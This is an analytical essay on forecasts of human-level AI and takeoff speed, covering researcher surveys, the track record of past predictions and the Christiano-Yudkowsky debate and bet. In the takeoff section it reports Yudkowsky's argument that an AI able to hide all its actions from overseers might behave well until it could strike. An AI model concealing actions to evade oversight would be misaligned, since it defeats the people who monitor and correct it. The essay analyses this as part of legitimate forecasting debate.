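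People outside the research community can have very different expectations. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reported that most of its respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned of "a real risk" that progress would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories know the newest systems better than most academics do, but because they chose to sign, the number of signatures doesn't measure how common the opinion is among their colleagues.

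Support for slowing AI progress may also be growing among researchers. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The two surveys had different questions and samples, and a researcher can want a slowdown without expecting a sudden takeoff.

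### What an average date hides

To get a single date, Grace and her colleagues first fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's three answers, giving that person's probability that the milestone arrives by year t. They then averaged the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The date for even odds is the year in which F, the average of the researchers' probabilities, reaches 50 percent. Suppose two researchers are sure of 2035, one is sure of 2060 and two are sure of 2110. The average is 40 percent from 2035 and rises to 60 percent in 2060, so the survey would report 2060, even though four of the five reject that date. A 10 percent chance by 2027 could likewise mean that every researcher sees a small chance, or that a tenth of them are certain and the rest see no chance.

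Researchers' forecasts vary widely. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some respondents gave dates centuries away. Both figures exclude the seven people who answered "never".

The larger sample in 2023 gave a more precise estimate of the average, but individual forecasts were no closer together. Many respondents seemed unaware of the disagreement. Forty-four percent thought their views on when high-level machine intelligence would exist differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's.

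Experts also disagree about nearer and more specific events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

### Speed after human-level AI

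In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median estimate was a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Most respondents therefore expected a gradual takeoff. But the mean estimate for two years was 19 percent, so a minority thought a fast transition much more likely than the others did.

Grace and her colleagues asked a similar question in all three of their surveys. They also asked about a dramatic speed-up in technology as a whole, which could happen without AI becoming vastly better than people. These were the median answers:

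| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, but the answers about speed barely changed. That is reasonable, because evidence that human-level AI is near is not necessarily evidence that it will improve quickly afterwards. But people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so small changes of opinion might also not show up in the medians.

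Answers again varied widely around the medians. In 2016 a quarter of respondents gave a chance of 1 percent or less that AI would be vastly better within two years, and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. The corresponding figures for a dramatic speed-up in technology were 5 and 50 percent.

A third question described the intelligence explosion itself. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, the argument ran, their improvements will speed up further progress, and within five years technology could be advancing more than ten times as fast. Respondents judged how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct". In 2016 they answered:

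| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely, and 29 percent thought it likely or quite likely. The median was almost exactly on the boundary between "about even" and "unlikely". Grace and colleagues report it as "about even", as they do for 2022 and 2023, which makes opinion in 2016 seem more favourable than it was. Still, the other half gave the argument at least a roughly even chance, while the AAAI panel of 2009 had been sceptical overall.

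These answers are hard to compare with those in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Müller and Bostrom asked how soon superintelligence would follow once machines could do most professions as well as a typical person. Grace and her colleagues started from the point when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so superintelligence should have been much closer. Yet respondents in both surveys gave a median chance of 10 percent that it would arrive within two years, which suggests that they did not think very carefully about the starting point.

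The later start also leaves out part of the takeoff. By the time machines can do every task better than people, they may have been doing AI research better for years. A respondent could therefore give a low chance of a dramatic speed-up afterwards either because they expected none at all or because they expected most of it to have happened over the preceding decade, as AI sped up research.

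## How accurate past forecasts were

Forecasts of human-level AI go back to the 1950s, so many of the predicted dates have passed and can be checked against what happened. The best-known early forecasts gave dates that were much too soon, while several from the past decade, at least for particular tasks, gave dates that were much too late.

### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Two researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year to compare them. They used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and left the date unchanged if the forecast was for something a little above or below human level.

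Two experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too distant to check during their career. The fifteen forecasts that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala thought the newer forecasts might well suffer from the same errors.

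The data only weakly support the claim that the expected date has always stayed twenty years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that most of the forecasts came from the previous decade or two, which is too short a period to show such a pattern. A twenty-year forecast made in 2010, for example, does not come due until 2030.

Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument from psychology. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody had seen a human-level AI, so nobody could learn from experience how to predict when one would arrive. It is also much easier to predict when steady work will finish a job than when someone will have a new idea. As an example, they asked how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an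 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and they took its age as a hint that a proof was not close. Fourteen years later, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude.

### A mistake about experts

The most striking result in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper was that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. The column that was read as identifying experts recorded how each person had reached a date, and "expert authority" was one of eight methods. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups.

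Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public. By then Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had repeated the false result. Armstrong regrouped the forecasts by the forecasters' actual fields:

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
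|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Each group is small, but the groups clearly differ. The difference does not show that the experts were more accurate, since human-level AI had not arrived.

AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection by removing duplicates, survey results entered as one person's forecast, and forecasts that the same person had repeated within ten years. It added some missing forecasts, for a final total of 65. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median of Armstrong and Sotala's dates stayed at 2030 after these changes.

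Even the cleaned collection is a poor sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. In AI Impacts' comparison, people who published a forecast also tended to give dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answered a survey. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* concluded that experts' public forecasts were probably too early, perhaps by decades. That follows only if experts who don't publish forecasts are more accurate, and the evidence since 2016 gives some reason to doubt that they are.

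### The Maes-Garreau law

Some critics suspect that forecasters date the singularity just early enough to save themselves from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT gave a talk about people who had predicted they would be able to copy their minds into computers. She compared each person's predicted date with the year that person would turn seventy. According to her colleague Brooks, the two matched in every case, but she did not keep the data.

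Kevin Kelly later named the "Maes-Garreau law" after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, he reported from his own small check that half of the forecasters expected the singularity before they would turn 100. This is weak support for the law, because a 40-year-old forecaster could choose any date in the next 60 years and still be counted.

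Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law on 55 forecasts of human-level AI for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and about nine would have done so by chance if the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over sixty years. The law also implies that older people should expect AI sooner than younger people do, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found almost no correlation between age and the expected wait (−0.017). It suggests the law could still hold for mind copying, which would prevent death more directly than human-level AI would.

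### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in enough detail for people to check. Armstrong and colleagues divided the description into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. In 531 judgments, the volunteers rated 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. Their paper, *Assessing Kurzweil*, also reports harsher judgments from a second, less carefully organised group.

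Kurzweil rated his own accuracy much higher. In early 2010 he counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct or nearly so, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 127 of 147 as correct or nearly so and admitted that three were wrong. Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, was by far the strictest judge, though he used a different list of Kurzweil's predictions.

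| Scorer | Predictions | Right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | A list from Wikipedia | 7% |

Part of the difference comes from how dates are treated. Kurzweil counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a couple of years. He also argued that if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033, he would lose his bet with Kapor but his vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics thought he was wrong by centuries.

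He also interpreted the wording of his predictions generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he counted music players clipped to sleeves, as well as jackets with pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and he defended this prediction by saying that some existed and that he had never said they would be common.

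A forecaster's score also depends on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. This gave Kurzweil one success out of two, although the only surprising part had failed.

As with Brooks's scorecard, the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100 percent, mostly for very cautious predictions and for betting against other people's bad ones. Kurzweil often gets credit for predicting in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks, but IEEE Spectrum points out that the French were already doing so in 1987, on almost three million terminals.

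Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 percent accuracy was impressive for such specific predictions. But they thought Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions showed that he learned little from his mistakes. They therefore trusted his model of computing growth more than his judgment, which seems fair. The results also help little in judging his date of 2045 for the singularity, because being right about portable computers doesn't make a forecaster right about superintelligence.

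### Simon, Minsky and their sceptics

AI's founders were the most famous optimists. In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth meeting, McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues said they thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language, forming concepts or making machines improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available at the time, because the organisers knew computers well and had divided the problem sensibly. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus made a more accurate forecast, although he was a philosopher with no training in AI. He compared the field to alchemy and correctly predicted that its early successes would stall, partly because computers could not handle ambiguity and context in language, though he wrongly suggested that digital computers were near their limits.

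Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote, also wrongly, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep jobs in rough surroundings or face to face with others. But Simon's reason was that such work would be cheaper to leave to people, which doesn't narrow his claim about what machines would be able to do.

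Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. His most quoted forecast, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, is less reliably attributed. *Life* magazine reported it in 1970, but Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article exaggerated what a Stanford robot could do and called Alan Turing "Ronald". A researcher who had helped the reporter said that many of its quotations were invented or out of context. Minsky later said that he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could find no record of him endorsing it before 1981.

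Many of their colleagues were more cautious. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped to organise the Dartmouth meeting, suggested at a 1961 event that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, resembling a neural network, in which no single component had a simple job. At the same event, McCarthy tried and failed to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Most of the specialists in Michie's 1972 poll also expected a wait of more than twenty years, though a poll taken ten years earlier might have found more enthusiasm.

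Muehlhauser's review is also evidence against the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. The collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems for particular jobs, and researchers who remembered the 1960s warned their younger colleagues against promising more.

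### Forecasts that were too late

When Grace and her colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, they also asked for forecasts about particular tasks. The table compares four of the combined forecasts with what happened.

| Task | Even odds by about | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
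| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Regularly find and prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2060 | Largely achieved in 2026 |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on problems from the previous year's Putnam, a very difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The best human entrant had scored 90. It is less clear whether AI has met the research milestone, which required it to choose the theorems as well as prove them. People supplied the problems that OpenAI's model solved in October, and Alpöge guided Claude's early work on the Riemann hypothesis. Still, AI was proving important new theorems more than thirty years before the forecast date.

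These examples do not show that the survey's dates were generally too late. Its largest error was on mathematics, and its date for laundry was too early. Long forecasts are also hard to judge before their dates arrive, because events in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2050 was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2050. By contrast, every forecast in Armstrong and Sotala's sample that had failed by 2012 was too early, because human-level AI did not exist then.

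Forecasts for a fixed date in the near future avoid this difficulty. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters predicted, among other things, how AI would perform by mid-2025. The institute published the forecasters' scores in September 2025. The table gives the probabilities the forecasters had assigned to the results that AI achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
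|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21% | 9% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 9% | 2% |

A good forecaster will sometimes see a 10 percent event happen, but should rarely see four out of four. Better language models produced all four results, so the results are not independent. They are good evidence that both groups underestimated those models, but weaker evidence that the groups generally expect too little. Test scores can also rise faster than AI's usefulness at work, so someone who underestimated the scores may not have been equally wrong about human-level AI.

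### Whether the two errors share a cause

People may have made both errors because they judged how hard a task was for a machine by how hard it is for a person. The founders of AI saw computers do calculations that few people could manage, and expected language and vision to follow easily. Some also believed that a program that mastered chess would reveal the core of human thought. Researchers may have made the same mistake in 2016, when they expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match the best Putnam entrants. The mistake was avoidable, since Moravec had pointed out in the 1980s that many adult intellectual tasks are easier for computers than the physical skills of a small child.

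This explains why forecasters put tasks in the wrong order, but not the results of the tournament, where people were predicting scores on particular tests and could see recent progress. A remark Shannon made in 1963 fits those results better. He wrote that people tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their forecasts are usually "far too conservative". But this habit should also have made the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s too late.

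According to Amara's law, which Brooks discusses in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The law fits Simon's forecasts for ten and twenty years ahead but not the tournament, in which people underestimated progress over only three years.

The early failures may have caused some of the later caution. In 1984 McDermott chaired a discussion at which senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", and the profession remembered the warning. Researchers who had learned to distrust bold forecasts might have become too cautious. This is plausible for people whose reputations and funding depended on AI, but the superforecasters had less at stake and their forecasts were even less accurate. They may have treated the field's long history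 of disappointment as a reason to expect more disappointment, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Adding twenty years to every forecast to correct for Simon's and Minsky's errors would have made the Putnam forecast less accurate by moving its date from 2050 to 2070.

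## Christiano against Yudkowsky: sudden or gradual progress

Most forecasts whose dates have passed were about when AI would reach some level, so they are little help in judging how fast it would improve after that. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed a way to judge this in his essay "Takeoff speeds". The essay became the main case for gradual progress, and in 2021 Yudkowsky attacked it passage by passage. The two then spent weeks looking for something they could bet on.

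### A test based on world output

Christiano predicted that world output would finish doubling over a four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Output that doubles in four years grows by an average of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. The table gives one invented example in which his prediction holds and one in which it fails, both starting from an output of 100.

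| Year | Gradual: growth | Gradual: output | Sudden: growth | Sudden: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 10% | 120 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 15% | 138 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 25% | 173 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 30% | 224 | 3% | 119 |
| 7 | 50% | 337 | 10% | 131 |
| 8 | 100% | 673 | 200% | 394 |

On the gradual path, output more than doubles between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, and the first one-year doubling comes in year 8. On the sudden path, output grows by only 20 percent in the four years before it triples.

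Christiano called the gradual outcome "slow takeoff", but it would still be extremely fast. The world economy would have to grow almost twice as fast as China's did in its best decades, when it grew by about 10 percent a year. One writer complained, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, that people would wrongly take "slow" to mean that AI was far off. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a later model of this kind of takeoff by Tom Davidson. In that model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

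Christiano thought gradual progress was more likely, but he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky thought the test did not correctly describe what he expected. In a chat transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Christiano described a fast takeoff as growth rising from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent. Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so there would never be a year of 3,000 percent growth. He would accept the test if an AI consuming the solar system counted as a doubling of output.

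### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano's main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI would be worth an enormous amount, so many well-funded groups will try to build it.
2. A slightly worse version is easier to build, so someone will be able to build it earlier.
3. The slightly worse version would be worth almost as much, so someone will build it and use it.
4. AI will therefore transform the economy before anyone has an AI that could take over the world.

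Christiano considered a company that could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. He reasoned that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have raised $5 billion to train an AI that would radically transform the world, and earned huge profits in the meantime.

He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that before any AI is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he sketched how AI might take over the research. People double AI's abilities once a year until AI can do the work as fast as they can. The next doubling then takes six months, the one after that three, and each later one half as long as the one before, so all the remaining doublings would fit into a single year. He considered this the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible, but thought it rather unlikely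 because people and AI working together would probably make faster progress than AI alone.

Yudkowsky mainly attacked the third step. He argued that an AI with 95 percent of the necessary technology might have less than 10 percent of the effect, as chimpanzees do compared with people. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its actions would behave well to avoid getting caught, but one that could hide everything might strike. Regulation could also keep weaker AI from mattering. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. Better AI would then add little to the economy until it was powerful enough to ignore the regulators.

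He also returned to his comparison of self-improvement with a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 more and grows if it leads to 1.001. But a reaction just past that threshold can still grow slowly, as it did in the Chicago pile.

Yudkowsky's other main objection was to the first step. He thought that even if a trillion dollars went into AI, the decisive design might lie outside the mainstream, where one group could spend $1 billion before anyone else had spent $100 million. The Wright brothers, for example, built their aeroplane while most of the money in transport was going elsewhere. When Yudkowsky raised this again in a later conversation, Christiano agreed that his own view depended on the decisive research being in the mainstream. So far it has been, since the most capable systems of 2026 descend from the language models that were already attracting heavy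 investment in 2021.

### AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps

Christiano thought the history of technology was on his side, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts had been collecting historical cases to see how common such exceptions were. Its researchers measured the size of a jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the old rate:

size of jump = (new value − value predicted by the trend) / (earlier progress per year)

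If the earlier trend was exponential, the same calculation works with logarithms. Over about a thousand years, for example, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. That is another 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' own estimate is about 7,000 years.

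Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends. Ten events clearly moved a measure more than 100 years ahead of its trend, and five more moved one ahead by 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events seemed to move a measure ahead by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too irregular to be sure. The table gives examples from the full collection, which AI Impacts (2015) kept updating until 2021.

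| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Paris Gun, a German cannon, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 years |
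| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given cost | No clear jump |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | Less than 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Playing strength | None of more than 10 years |

The results depend heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in explosive power per pound, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. The 1858 transatlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

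The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier ships better.

Grace found that 32 percent of the trends had at least one large, clear jump, and that such jumps made up 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. She concluded that the jumps were more common than she had thought. But AI Impacts had looked for technologies that seemed likely to have had jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general.

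AI Impacts considered the arguments for a jump in AI itself in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). It found no compelling reason to think a large jump more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, but still considered the question open. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, published on the same day as Christiano's essay, Grace (2018) regretted how rarely the debate had changed anyone's mind.

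### What the history of bridges says about AI

Christiano used this history to argue that AI would probably develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars and solar panels. He saw nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what was plausible, with someone perhaps spending $100 billion for a chance at decisive power. He asked Yudkowsky for other examples of technologies with such sudden effects. Yudkowsky suggested the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and Christiano replied that engineers had to improve it a great deal before it mattered.

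Carl Shulman, who had written about computing overhangs with Sandberg, made the statistical point more carefully in another discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that single discoveries rarely dominate when thousands or millions of people are looking for improvements, and that this has been true in computer science. He expected AI to speed up its own development dramatically, but he said that anyone who also predicted a huge leap from one algorithm at just that time was adding a separate and unlikely event.

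Yudkowsky thought bridges and atomic weapons were irrelevant to the question. He compared Christiano and Shulman to someone who watches the first humans appear and tries to predict their future from how high other species fly. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answered that the comparison with bridges required only that people were trying hard to improve both bridges and AI, not that the two were alike.

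AI Impacts' results give some support to Cotra. Sixteen of its measures were features of particular products, such as the length of a bridge, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the doubtful ones. The other 22, which included several measures of overall performance, averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's view that progress is steadier on the things people most want to improve.

But the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic supports Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, and then all the gains counted at once. Steady progress can therefore produce a sudden result, although people who followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this one. None of the technologies AI Impacts studied could do research on itself, so the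 history cannot directly test Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a jump.

### Smooth in hindsight

Yudkowsky also thought that after any surprise, people who liked smooth graphs could always find a measure in past data that made it seem predictable, even if they had not predicted it.

The main example was Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, years before many experts had expected it. Christiano pointed to a chart of computer Go that someone had made in 2014, so nobody could have chosen it to make AlphaGo look unsurprising. Before AlphaGo, programs had gained about 200 rating points a year. AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012:

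3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress in about 5 years

The successor was therefore 11 years ahead of the trend. At least two of those years came from using more computing power, and Christiano thought DeepMind's method overstated the difference between strong programs. In the same discussion, he first put the real lead at about five years, then raised his estimate to about ten, which is just enough to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

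His explanation was that few people had worked on Go before a large company put a whole team on it. He did not expect a similar jump with human-level AI, because the industry would already be spending as much as it usefully could. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since any jump might show only that too few people had been working on the problem.

They had the same trouble in November 2021 with EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought the EfficientZero paper, if correct, refuted Christiano's view. By an outside estimate, the previous DeepMind program would have needed four times as much play to do as well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about four times and two times, so he did not find another fourfold gain remarkable. He also doubted that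 DeepMind had tried hard to make its programs learn these games from so little play.

### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano was frustrated that Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as surprises for gradualists. Christiano had not found either especially surprising. He told Yudkowsky that to claim credit for later events, "you've got to be able to say something in advance", and he offered to bet on almost anything about AI.

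Part of the problem was that Yudkowsky's forecasts were less specific. Suppose he gives each of five dramatic events a 20 percent chance and Christiano gives each a 5 percent chance. If the events are independent and none happens, Christiano's forecasts made that outcome 2.4 times as likely:

0.95⁵ / 0.80⁵ = 0.774 / 0.328 = 2.4

If one of these events happens, Yudkowsky deserves some credit for it. But without numerical forecasts, people would remember that surprise and forget the four events that did not happen.

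Yudkowsky found betting difficult for a different reason. He expected the biggest surprise to come just before the end of the world, too late for him to collect on a bet. He thought established trends would usually continue until then, so he would make the same forecast as Christiano on most measurable questions. Cotra suggested choosing a group of AI tests and betting on how many would have scores that rose faster than their trends. Yudkowsky liked the idea in principle but doubted that they could agree on what counted as breaking a trend. He also suspected that developers would target the tests, which would keep the scores on trend.

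World output seemed a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true. But Yudkowsky could not win this bet while the world still existed, because he would win only if the catastrophe came first. Christiano later suggested paying him if output grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before.

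During these conversations, Christiano also made several forecasts that he didn't bet on, and at least two have turned out badly. He thought competitors would soon reduce the large profit margins of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Instead, Nvidia became the world's most valuable company.

He also suggested that revenue from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting from $10 million in 2021, that gives $160 million in 2025. Late that year, Anthropic announced that its coding agent alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Yudkowsky had said he would not be surprised by a massive leap within two years, or by no progress for five. That forecast is too broad to deserve much credit. The growth also came in a market with several competing products, as Christiano would have expected.

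### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which top high-school students have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve a total of six problems. In November 2021 Christiano at first thought an AI was very unlikely to win a gold medal by 2025. He raised his estimate after looking through old problems and seeing how often contestants had won gold with only four correct answers. He set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022.

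| Result at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest can win gold under its time limits | 8% | 16% | Happened in 2025 |
| An AI built before the contest can solve the hardest problem | 4% | No forecast | Apparently did not happen |

They measured the stake in bits. The winner gains one bit of credit if the forecast that came true was twice as probable in his view as in the loser's:

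If an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

If no AI wins gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits for Christiano

Christiano said that if he lost, he might raise his estimated probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent.

The 2024 contest nearly settled the bet. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* reports that Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems, though it took far longer than contestants are allowed. It scored 28 points, one short of gold.

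In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's account that the model worked within the normal time limits and without the internet or other tools. Google DeepMind reported the same score two days later. Both systems got 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold, and missed the sixth problem.

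Some people had thought the deadline was the end of 2025. According to the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wanted the result to depend on an AI built before the contest. OpenAI's and DeepMind's systems met that stricter condition, and he confirmed that the market should pay out in Yudkowsky's favour.

Yudkowsky won, but the result was only one bit of evidence. If the bet were a fair test of their overall ways of thinking, someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano had warned that it wasn't a fair test. He had no long trend to extend, few people had been working on the problem, and solving it was not worth much money, so his argument about crowded and valuable fields hardly applied. He described his estimate as an intuition about a subject he had never worked in. Both men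 had also spent little time on the question.

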